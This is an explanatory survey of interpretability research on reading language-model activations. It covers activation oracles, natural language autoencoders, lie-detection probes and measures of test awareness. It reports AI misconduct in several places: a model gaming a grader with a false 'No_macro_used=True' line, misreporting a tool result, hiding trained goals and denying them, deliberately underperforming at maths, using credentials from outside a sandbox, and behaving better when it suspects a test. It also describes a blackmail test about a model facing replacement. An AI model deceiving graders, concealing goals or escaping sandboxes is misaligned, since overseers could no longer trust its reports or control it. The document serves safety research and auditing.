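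The averaging loses detail. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as a judge, picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time from the turn-averaged features and 95% of the time from the ordinary ones. But it preferred the turn-averaged features as a full description of the turn in 77% of comparisons. Anthropic presents these as early results. An averaged feature is available only once the turn is complete, so a monitor relying on it could hold back a finished answer but could not stop one partway through.

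## Translating internal activity into sentences

Unlike a list of words or features, a sentence can show how concepts relate to each other. A verbalizer is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in sentences. The two main kinds are activation oracles, which answer questions about an activation, and natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe an activation without being given a question.

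### Activation oracles

In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues build on a 2024 method called LatentQA. They run the model under study, the target, on a text and save some of its activations. They then give the oracle, a copy of the target with extra training, a prompt containing a layer number, a placeholder for each saved activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"

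As the oracle processes the prompt, the software adds each saved activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder, after rescaling the two to the same length. If *h* is the oracle's activation, *v* is the saved one, and ‖ ‖ stands for length, the result is:

*h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖*

For example, if *h* is (3, 4), with length 5, and *v* is (0, 2), with length 2, then *h′* is (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). The oracle then generates its answer as any language model would.

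The researchers trained each oracle on about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the target was given an instruction, such as to act like a pirate, and the oracle answered questions about the assistant's behaviour. In the second, the oracle answered yes-or-no questions about texts with known labels. In the third, it predicted up to 20 tokens that came before or after the saved activations. Researchers can produce this third kind from any text because it needs no labels.

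The researchers then tested the oracles on models trained to conceal information. One set consisted of 20 copies of Google's Gemma 2 9B, each trained to play the game Taboo by hinting at a secret word without saying it. The oracle had trained only on activations from the original Gemma, yet it named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On another task, in which models followed encoded instructions that they had learned not to reveal, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%. For each task, they wrote two versions of the question, used separate prompts to choose the better one, and reported its score.

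The wording of the question matters a great deal. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) tested an oracle on a model that was recommending whether to walk or drive. The activations included those for the words of the recommendation itself, so the answer should have been easy to find. The oracle was right 2 times out of 16 when asked "What answer is this model going to give?" On the same activations, it was right 7 times when asked "What is the model recommending?" and 11 times when asked "Is the model going to say walk or drive?"

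Even 11 correct answers are weak evidence, because random guessing between the two options would produce about 8, and would produce 11 or more about one time in ten. When an oracle finds nothing, the wording of the question may be the cause. *Committed Before Reasoning* concludes that researchers need to check each wording on a case where they know the answer.

Oracles also don't indicate how confident they are. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compares five ways to estimate an oracle's confidence. For free-text answers, the best method was to have the oracle answer twenty times and measure how often the answers agreed. If a researcher can list the possible answers in advance, having the oracle score each one directly works better.

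### How a natural language autoencoder learns

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which explain activations without needing a question, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). They also trained oracles and found that simple rewordings of the question shifted the oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. They point out that an oracle can use cues in the question to guess a plausible answer.

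An NLA consists of two modified copies of the target model. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. If the result is close to the original, the text must have carried much of the original's information. Researchers can therefore use the similarity between the two activations as a training score, even though nobody knows the correct description.

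The verbalizer's prompt contains an instruction to explain a vector and a special token marking where the vector goes. The software replaces that token's starting vector with the activation, multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then writes four or five short paragraphs. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one under study, takes this text as input. A fitted matrix and offset then convert its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

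An ordinary copy of the model writes nonsense at this point because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore give the verbalizer and the reconstructor a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" there. They then train the verbalizer to write this summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. Opus sees only the text, so its summaries are guesses about the activation, and the researchers acknowledge that these guesses introduce unknown biases.

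The next stage is reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high score. In the NLAs for open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of each activation. An explanation scores higher when the reconstructor can use it to recreate the original activation more closely. The reconstructor trains on the same explanations. A penalty for straying too far from the warm start's style helps keep the text readable, but the score does not directly reward true statements.

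The researchers measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

*FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)*

Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and always guessing it gives a squared error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If the reconstructor produces (0.6, 0.4) for the first and (0.4, 0.6) for the second, each has a squared error of 0.32, so the FVE is 1 − 0.32/0.5 = 0.36. If it produces (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), the error falls to 0.18 and the FVE rises to 0.64. (Real NLAs also rescale all activations to the same length.)

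These values are close to the real ones. The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6–0.8. Their reconstructions therefore miss at least a fifth of the variance in the activations. Each of these NLAs reads only one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model.

NLAs can suggest explanations that nobody had thought to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. In one such case, the NLA's explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. This led the researchers to examine the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language.

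### Changing a rhyme by editing the explanation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model completed with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They used the NLA to read the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. In shortened form, the explanation described:

- a comic poem about an animal, probably a rabbit
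- playful verse with the heading "Foolish poetry!", about a rabbit that eats carrots
- casual amateur writing, including a line about wearing a white jacket
- a joke whose second line reveals the animal
- a line break that sets up an ending such as "He was a hungry rabbit"

The prompt contained no heading or white jacket. The explanation does mention the rabbit throughout, which suggests that the model had already planned its rhyme. But the verbalizer is also a capable language model and might have guessed "rabbit" from the carrot.

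To test this, the researchers edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations. The researchers then subtracted the original from the edited one and added the difference to the target model's activation, at the line break only. When the added vector was at least half as long as the activation, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit". One new version was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit succeeded about half the time, and some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

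The earlier swap of "spider" for "ant" was stronger evidence, because it changed the answer to a number that the swap never mentioned. Here the edited text contains the word "mouse", so the edit might just make the model more likely to write that word. The researchers then tried an edit that did not name the new answer. They asked the model for an odd number while a hidden instruction promised a reward for even ones, and it usually gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, it gave odd numbers more often. This result is fragile, since the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to occur through Anthropic's public service.

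### How often the explanations are false

The verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a private code, in which ordinary words carry information that a human reader would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. If the information depended on exact wording, these changes should have made the reconstruction much worse, but the fraction of variance explained (FVE) fell only slightly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports a similar result in an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. When another model reworded an explanation, the reconstruction typically moved only 2.1% as far as it did when the explanation was replaced with one for a different activation. About 5% of the rewordings changed the reconstruction much more, and a reader could not have told which ones.

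False statements are a more serious problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a model compare the claims in explanations with the text the target model had read. They found a substantial rate of false claims, which stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details. One explanation correctly said a text was about Korean historical records but named a source the text did not mention.

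True claims were also more likely to recur in the explanations of neighbouring tokens. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) therefore advises reading explanations for their themes and confirming findings by other methods. These checks cover only claims about the text, since nobody can directly verify what the model was planning.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) independently measured the problem in four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. They had one language model split each explanation into separate claims and compare them with the source text. They gave another model only the explanation and had it pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates.

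| Target model | Claims that the text contradicts or does not support | True continuation picked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

The explanations contain a lot of real information but also many unreliable statements. For example, when a text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one explanation correctly identified the topic as the singer's real name but gave three wrong names, including Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell.

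The middle column shows the percentage of claims that are unsupported, meaning that the text neither states nor implies them. An unsupported claim can still be true of the model, so the NLA's correct statement that the model was planning to write "rabbit" could count as unsupported.

When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. This differs from Anthropic's finding that the rate stayed flat, perhaps because the models and judges were different. Better reconstruction did not make the explanations more truthful in either case.

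Lek and colleagues think that the way explanations are scored is part of the problem. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. An explanation that correctly rules out up and down is informative, but it doesn't improve the reconstructor's best single guess, because the average of right and left is zero, the same as the average of all four directions. The explanation therefore gets no credit. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the text, and rewards text that helps remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, for example, knowing that up is impossible helps. On three models, this limited the growth in unsupported claims while keeping the explanations useful.

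A more direct remedy is to reward true statements. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added such a reward for the last 50 steps of training, using a language model to check claims against the text. The claims became substantially more accurate, but the NLA became less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had added to the activations. When they used the reward throughout a long training run, the explanations became vague and hedged. The reward also can't directly correct claims about the model's reasoning, because the language model checking them has nothing to compare them with.

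### Identifying an activation without describing what it does

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the main problem with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), that a false explanation can score as well as a correct one, would remain even if NLAs made fewer factual errors. They imagine an explanation that makes two claims about an activation, that it responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the activation. The second could be replaced with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class. If the replacement doesn't change the reconstruction, the score stays the same.

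They accept that the rhyme edit showed something real about the model, but say the evidence came from the steering rather than the reconstruction score. Steering tests whether an activation has the effect that an explanation claims. They therefore propose labelling claims about an activation's purpose as hypotheses until the claims pass such a test. The most important claims are the hardest to test, because nobody can directly observe whether a model has a hidden goal or believes it is being tested. Anthropic uses NLAs partly to look for these.

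Denamganaï tested part of this argument by using the reconstructor to turn competing explanations into activations and checking which came closest to the real activation. The NLA's own explanation came closer than explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But compared with versions of itself with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", it came closer only 60.2% of the time. The margin of error, from 47% to 73%, includes the 50% expected from guessing.

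Changing one word turned the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, but the reconstruction was already about 22 degrees from the real activation. A single false detail therefore makes little difference to the score, as expected from Šekrst and Geld's argument.

The result comes from a draft paper on one NLA, and the 60.2% is based on 35 conversations. The test also assumes that the original explanation was true, which is doubtful because Lek and colleagues found that the text did not support about 93% of the claims made by Anthropic's NLA for the same target model. If a claim was already false before it was changed, neither version was true, so the test may understate how well the reconstructor can distinguish true claims from false ones. The changed claims were also all about the conversation, so the test gives no direct evidence on claims about a model's plans.

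Bazzani and Mossing provide some evidence on the other side, though Mossing also worked on the original NLA paper. They asked Qwen3-8B to infer the age of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of these questions, the model answered more accurately from NLA explanations of its activations than from the text itself. The explanations apparently brought out information that the model encoded but could not report. A stronger reader may benefit less, because Claude Opus 4.8 inferred these things from the text alone much better than Qwen3-8B did.

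This shows that an explanation can reveal what an activation contains, but not whether it can reveal why the model acted as it did. To test that, Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen3-8B thirty multiple-choice questions with a mark beside each correct answer, then one with the mark beside a wrong answer. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark to see if its answer changed. A judge then tried to tell from an NLA explanation whether the mark had caused the mistake.

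Scores on this test did not improve after the first 100 steps of training, and none of the researchers' changes to the NLA improved them. The researchers suggest that activations may contain little information about how the model would have behaved under other conditions. They also cite earlier work in which NLAs predicted the effects of prompt changes on a model's behaviour no better than a method that used only the transcript.

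### Whose knowledge the verbalizer reports

A verbalizer can also answer from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this on LatentQA and an older method. They trained a target model on facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods, and asked the verbalizers about them. Neither answered any question correctly. When the researchers taught such facts to the verbalizer instead, the LatentQA verbalizer answered correctly 12–45% of the time, depending on the question, although the target had never learned these facts.

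They also found that some earlier tests did not require activations. On one set of questions, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 64% when given only the original text, the same as the LatentQA verbalizer.

The Taboo models provide a better test because only the target model has learned which word is secret. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs to twelve such models without retraining the verbalizers, and the explanations named the secret word at 14–27% of token positions.

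The verbalizers might still have guessed the secret word from the hints that the models write. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns of this problem, called text inversion, in which a verbalizer reconstructs nearby text from an activation and bases its answer on that text. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used an NLA to describe the difference between each Taboo model's activations and the original model's. This recovered the secret word for most of the models. If both models read the same text, subtraction should remove much of what the text contributes, so the NLA is less likely to have relied on hints.

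### The cost of a sentence

An NLA writes about 500 tokens to explain one activation. Explaining every token of a 1,000-token answer would take about 500,000 tokens, each generated by a model about as large as the one being studied. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider explaining every token impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. For the same reason, Anthropic rules out using NLAs to monitor a model at large scale during training.

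Training an NLA also takes a lot of computation. For Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 processors, or about 576 processor-hours. Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B in 90 hours on a slightly newer type of processor. An oracle that answers yes or no also needs much less computation to use than an NLA, but each answer still requires running a full language model.

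Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce the computation needed by averaging the activations over a window of tokens and explaining the average. With a window of 64 tokens, a 1,000-token answer would need 16 explanations, or about 8,000 tokens. This worked well for detecting when a model had made up a record, because the signs appeared throughout the invented passage. But it worked badly for Taboo, where the secret word appeared mostly in explanations from the start of the answer and was lost in the average.

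For now, verbalizers are therefore tools for offline audits. Anthropic has used NLAs to examine models before release and, in a contest, to uncover a motive that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. In a live system, a probe could choose a few suspicious tokens for an NLA to explain while the operator held back the model's answer. But a person or another model would still have to decide what to do based on the explanation, and none of these studies measured how often such a system would raise false alarms on live traffic.

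## Detecting deception, test awareness and cheating

A model might lie to a user, behave well because it has recognised a test, or mislead the software that grades its work, without any sign of this in its text. Researchers have therefore looked for signs in its activations. Their results are hard to check because nobody can look up what a model believes or why it acted.

### Apollo Research's deception probe

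In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that a simple probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with a false positive rate of 1%. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving rebuilt the probe at the UK's AI Security Institute. Following Apollo's method, they put short statements of fact after an instruction either to be honest or to deceive. They cut the last five words from each statement and trained the probe on the activations at the last five remaining tokens. The probe scores a new reply by averaging its scores over the reply's tokens, leaving out any written reasoning.

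Cooney and colleagues could reproduce Apollo's result only by following its published code, which appears to differ from the paper. The paper describes averaging the token scores within each harmless reply, then setting the threshold so that 1% of replies exceed it. The code pools the tokens from all the replies and sets the threshold so that 1% of tokens exceed it, which means a 500-token reply counts a hundred times as much as a five-token one. After Cooney and colleagues corrected this, the probe caught 73.2% of the deceptive replies in a role-playing test, down from 96%.

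Apollo's researchers had warned that the threshold was unstable, and that a small change such as reading a different layer could greatly change how many lies the probe caught. Cooney and colleagues also cite earlier tests in which similar probes did poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Even with the original 1% false positive rate, most of the alarms in live use would be false if lies were rare.

### Why reliable labels are missing

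To measure how many lies a detector catches, researchers need examples they know to be lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers don't have such examples. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. A model capable of this could behave well in every test and differently afterwards.

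They compare deception in models with deception in animals and people. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape alone. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets the door opened, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent thinks. An experimenter could test whether the dog is more like the poker player by seeing if it stops whining when its owner is clearly sceptical.

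Many models in deception research may not be trying to deceive anyone. In one earlier study, researchers trained a model to give wrong answers to any user named Alice. The model probably gives these answers as a trained reflex, without trying to make Alice believe them. Smith and colleagues point out that such a reflex may have little in common internally with strategic deception, so a detector could work perfectly on one and fail on the other.

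Models trained to be honest assistants rarely deceive unprompted, so researchers often put them in fictional scenarios that encourage deception, as Apollo did. It is then unclear whether the model is trying to deceive anyone or is following an instruction to play a deceptive character. Some prompts also seem to change what the model takes to be true, in which case a statement that contradicts its earlier answers may be sincere.

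One workaround is to look for statements the model believes to be false, regardless of why it makes them. Smith and colleagues think this helps, but researchers must still establish what the model believes.

### Test sets that check what a model believes

In Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of lies and honest replies, a model's beliefs are inferred from its other answers. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a reply in one part of the collection counts as a lie if the researchers instructed the model to deceive and it gave the wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise judges correctly. The collection covers several kinds of lie. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports that detectors built for one kind often fail on another, especially if nothing in the transcript reveals the lie.

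Wrong labels may explain some of those failures. In another part of Liars' Bench, a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly when the wording is innocent but incorrectly when the wording suggests a harmful purpose. The dataset treats the wrong answer as a lie told to prevent harm. Cooney and colleagues had a second model check the supposedly correct answers for Llama-3.3-70B. The second model disagreed with the label on 13% of the replies labelled honest and 34% of those labelled as lies. If the second model was right, a perfect lie detector would appear to miss about a third of the lies.

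Cooney and colleagues then made their own test set from model organisms, models deliberately trained to have a known fault. They trained 13, based on two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, to have hidden behaviours such as making up citations or doing badly at maths in English. One model treats the user as a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it uses the feminine form of "I went". When asked directly, it answers that it does not know the user's gender, although it has just written in its chain of thought that it does.

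This written reasoning is the main evidence that the denial is a lie. But the researchers had trained the models on examples of such reasoning, so the models might have learned to write it without holding the belief. To check, the researchers asked new questions in which the user's gender mattered but was not the subject. The models based on Qwen 3.5 assumed the user was female in 60% of cases, and those based on Qwen 3.6 did so in 78%. An earlier model organism from another team, also trained to treat the user as female, assumed the user was male in 23% of cases.

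The table compares three detectors on prompted lies and on lies that the organisms learned in training. The Did-You-Lie probe reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer to the question "Did you lie in the last message?" The unrelated-questions classifier uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for 50 questions unrelated to the lie, and does not read activations. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest replies it does not flag, so guessing scores 0.5. The figures are medians.

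| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

On trained lies, the Apollo probe had an AUROC of 0.75, meaning it ranked a lie above an honest reply three times out of four, but at its actual threshold it did little better than guessing. The researchers had set that threshold on ordinary chat, so part of the failure may come from the threshold rather than from missing information in the activations. An operator who had no examples of the model's real lies would have the same difficulty choosing a threshold.

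Training also seems to have made some lies harder to detect. When Cooney and colleagues prompted an ordinary Qwen model to keep the user's gender secret, instead of training it to, the Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85. The Apollo probe scored about 0.5 in the same test, so it seems to have failed on this kind of secret whether the model was trained or prompted to keep it.

Across 31 open models with between 2 billion and about a trillion parameters, all the detectors tended to do better on the more capable models when the lies were prompted. Cooney and colleagues did not test whether this also holds for trained lies. They conclude that lie detectors may be useful alongside other auditing tools, but can't support confident claims, such as that there is less than a 5% chance a model believes it has a certain goal.

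### Training on 163,000 transcripts

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at the safety organisation FAR.AI reported much better results on some of the same organisms in *Telling FIBS* (October 2026). They collected 163,016 transcripts, half of them containing lies that a reader can identify from the transcript or from common knowledge. In some, a model gives a false answer and then insists that it was accurate. They trained several kinds of probe on these transcripts, then tested whether the probes could also detect lies that no reader could identify, such as a model's denial of a hidden goal.

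During a test, the software usually adds a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and fills in the model's reply. The probe scores the activations once with "Yes" filled in and once with "No", and the final score is the difference between the two. Subtracting cancels much of the effect of the conversation's subject. The model has to process a few extra tokens for each check, so the method does more than read existing activations.

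The researchers first tested the probes in 14 scenarios where an agent received an ordinary job and, in some runs, an instruction to carry out a secret task the user had not asked for. After each tool call, the software prompted the agent to say whether it had done anything beyond the user's request. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 at separating steps towards the secret task from harmless ones, slightly higher than the best monitor that read only the agents' actions. Because the agents were following instructions, the test resembles prompted lying more than spontaneous sabotage.

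False alarms could still be a problem. The researchers set the threshold for a 1% false positive rate using the same steps they tested on, so the rate could be higher on new tasks. On a second set of longer tasks, general questions caused too many false positives, so the researchers had to ask specifically about "a hidden side task", which is easier when they already know there is one.

For hidden goals, they used seven organisms from Cooney and colleagues and one of their own. Each organism lied when it denied its real goal and was honest when it denied goals it did not have. The probe's AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with a secret about the user's gender, and 0.63 on the one that deliberately did badly at maths.

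A much simpler method did about as well. It compares the probabilities the model gives to admitting and to denying that it answered untruthfully. Its median AUROC over the eight organisms was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. The model's output probabilities therefore contained the information, even though its written answer was a denial.

The researchers' own model organism shows how an audit could miss a hidden goal. When its instructions identify the user as a business customer, it steers users who ask about renting processors towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. With users of the free version, it behaves normally. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers while wrongly flagging 2% of honest ones. At the same false alarm rate, it flagged only 2% of the denials to free users.

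Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different persona with free users, one that does not "believe" it has the goal. If so, the probe is working correctly, because the denial is sincere in that context. An auditor who tested only the free version would still conclude that the model had nothing to hide. The maths organism may be similar, since the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour.

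The probes also worked on falsehoods that nobody had created for a test. Models developed in China often repeat the government's position on politically sensitive questions. On all but the smallest model, every probe separated false answers to such questions from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled the answers, and the researchers used only those it rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive. Real conversations would also include ambiguous answers.

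### A false report that may not have been planned

A reading can also make an answer seem less deceptive than it did at first. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model told the user the answer was 491 and did not mention the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined this case with their natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in sentences. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and had gone back to that answer afterward. They referred to deception only at the token where the model misreported the result. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

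An attribution graph supported part of this account. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the original problem, and they influenced the final answer more than the feature for the tool's 92. The graph is good evidence of where the answer came from, but the conclusion about intent depends more on the NLA, whose individual statements are often false.

### Measuring test awareness

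Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is in a test. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its results will make it look safer than it is. Developers can count how often a model mentions a test in writing, but this misses any unstated recognition.

One of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after learning that he plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But an NLA explanation of its activations included the sentence "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

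To measure test awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the NLA explain the activation at each one. A second model then checked whether any explanation referred to a test. If at least one did, they counted the whole transcript as showing awareness. Two of the researchers checked 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the second model on 97% of them.

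Nobody can observe the model's true belief, so the researchers could not compare their results with it. Instead, they made three changes that should raise or lower awareness and checked whether the measurement moved in the expected direction.

The researchers first compared real use with 16 evaluations, seven of the model's conduct and nine of its abilities. Of 50 real coding sessions at Anthropic, the method flagged two, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers took this 4% as a rough estimate of the background rate. The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing.

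A background rate based on 50 sessions is imprecise, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. An evaluation with a rate only slightly above 5% might therefore be no different from real use.

The researchers next steered the model in six evaluations, using a direction found by comparing a prompt that told the model it was being tested with a matching ordinary prompt. Measured awareness rose in all six when they steered towards the idea of a test and fell when they steered away from it, which shows that the measurement responds to the concept. But steering puts content about tests directly into the activations that the NLA reads, so this result is weaker evidence of how well the NLA detects awareness that arises naturally.

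Finally, the researchers had Claude rewrite the user's prompts in 11 evaluations to sound more realistic. One exam question about identifying a chemical became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a laboratory and wanted help with the readings. Measured test awareness was the same or lower in all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. This is the more convincing of the two interventions because the researchers changed only the text, not the activations.

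### What the blackmail test missed

The blackmail evaluation was the only one in which Opus 4.6 mentioned a test in writing in more than 5% of transcripts. The NLA also did worst on this evaluation, finding test awareness less often than the model stated it.

One reason is that 50 random tokens can easily miss a short written remark in a long response. If the remark takes up 1% of the tokens, all 50 will fall outside it about 60% of the time. But sampling is not the only reason, because the NLA explanations of tokens right next to the remark did not mention a test either. The researchers do not know why.

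The figures therefore can't be read as probabilities. If this method flags 20% of transcripts as showing awareness, the model doesn't necessarily believe it is in a test 20% of the time. The result depends partly on the arbitrary choice of 50 tokens, because each extra token is another chance to flag the transcript, correctly or by mistake. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the figures only to compare evaluations or conditions.

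Asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test would take less compute, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer the NLA. The model might combine clues in the full transcript that it had not combined while answering, and a deceptive model might give a false answer.

### What happens when researchers remove the awareness

Counting the transcripts in which a model suspects a test does not show whether that suspicion changes its behavior. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that Anthropic tested this on that model in 2025. The model said it suspected a test about 13% of the time, much more often than earlier models. Anthropic also found that features for ideas such as "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger during training and were active during blackmail tests.

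When the researchers suppressed these features, the model mentioned tests much less often. In some cases it also misbehaved more, so its good conduct in those tests had depended partly on the features. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Anthropic suggests that recognising a test may remind the model of its ethical principles without making it want to fool the tester.

Anthropic's later study of the Jacobian lens, which reads activations as ranked words, similarly found that removing the representations of "fake" and "fictional" brought out misconduct that had been concealed. It is still uncertain how closely a model altered this way resembles the same model in a situation it correctly believes is real.

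### Unspoken reasoning about a grader

During training, software often scores a model's work, and a model can learn to score well without doing the task properly. Anthropic found a possible case in a training transcript from Claude Mythos Preview. The model had to complete a programming task without using macros, which are shortcuts that expand into longer code. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its program.

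The program already showed that the model had broken the rule and made a false statement about it. The NLA's explanations suggested a motive, describing the added line as a way to mislead a grader that the model presumed would check the work. None of this reasoning appeared in the model's written output. However, the NLA is the only source for this motive, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not report testing it with an experiment on this transcript.

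The experiment described earlier did test the general idea on Opus 4.6. In it, the user wanted an odd number, but a hidden rule rewarded even ones. The model always gave an odd number without the rule, so the rule did affect its answers, but the model never mentioned the reward. NLA explanations indicated that it knew which answers the rule rewarded, suspected a test, and had not yet settled on an answer.

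When the researchers changed the model's representation of "reward" to "penalty" at a single token, it produced more odd numbers than when they steered it with a random vector, and it still answered with a number every time. This supports the claim that an unspoken representation of reward can influence an answer, but it does not show that Mythos Preview was reasoning in the same way about its macro.

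### Internal readings in Anthropic's system cards

Developers publish a system card with each major model to describe its abilities and risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, includes a measure of test awareness based on internal readings. cheema (2026) explains the procedure in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, and a judge gives it a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made.

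Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more for test awareness on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Mythos 5.2 may have recognised tests more often than this, because a transcript scores 5 or less if the model's awareness is unconnected to anything it does.

cheema's main criticism is that the card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour. A reader who knows that it affected a choice in 43% of transcripts still does not know whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Suppressing the awareness and repeating the audit, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, would be one way to find out.

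Test awareness affects how to read other results in the same release. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, a closed environment that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.2 may have behaved better partly because it recognised more tests, but this is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. Opus 5.5 used outside files or credentials in only 3.3% of scenarios, and its awareness figure was almost the same as that of Mythos 5.1. However, the awareness figures come from a different set of tests.

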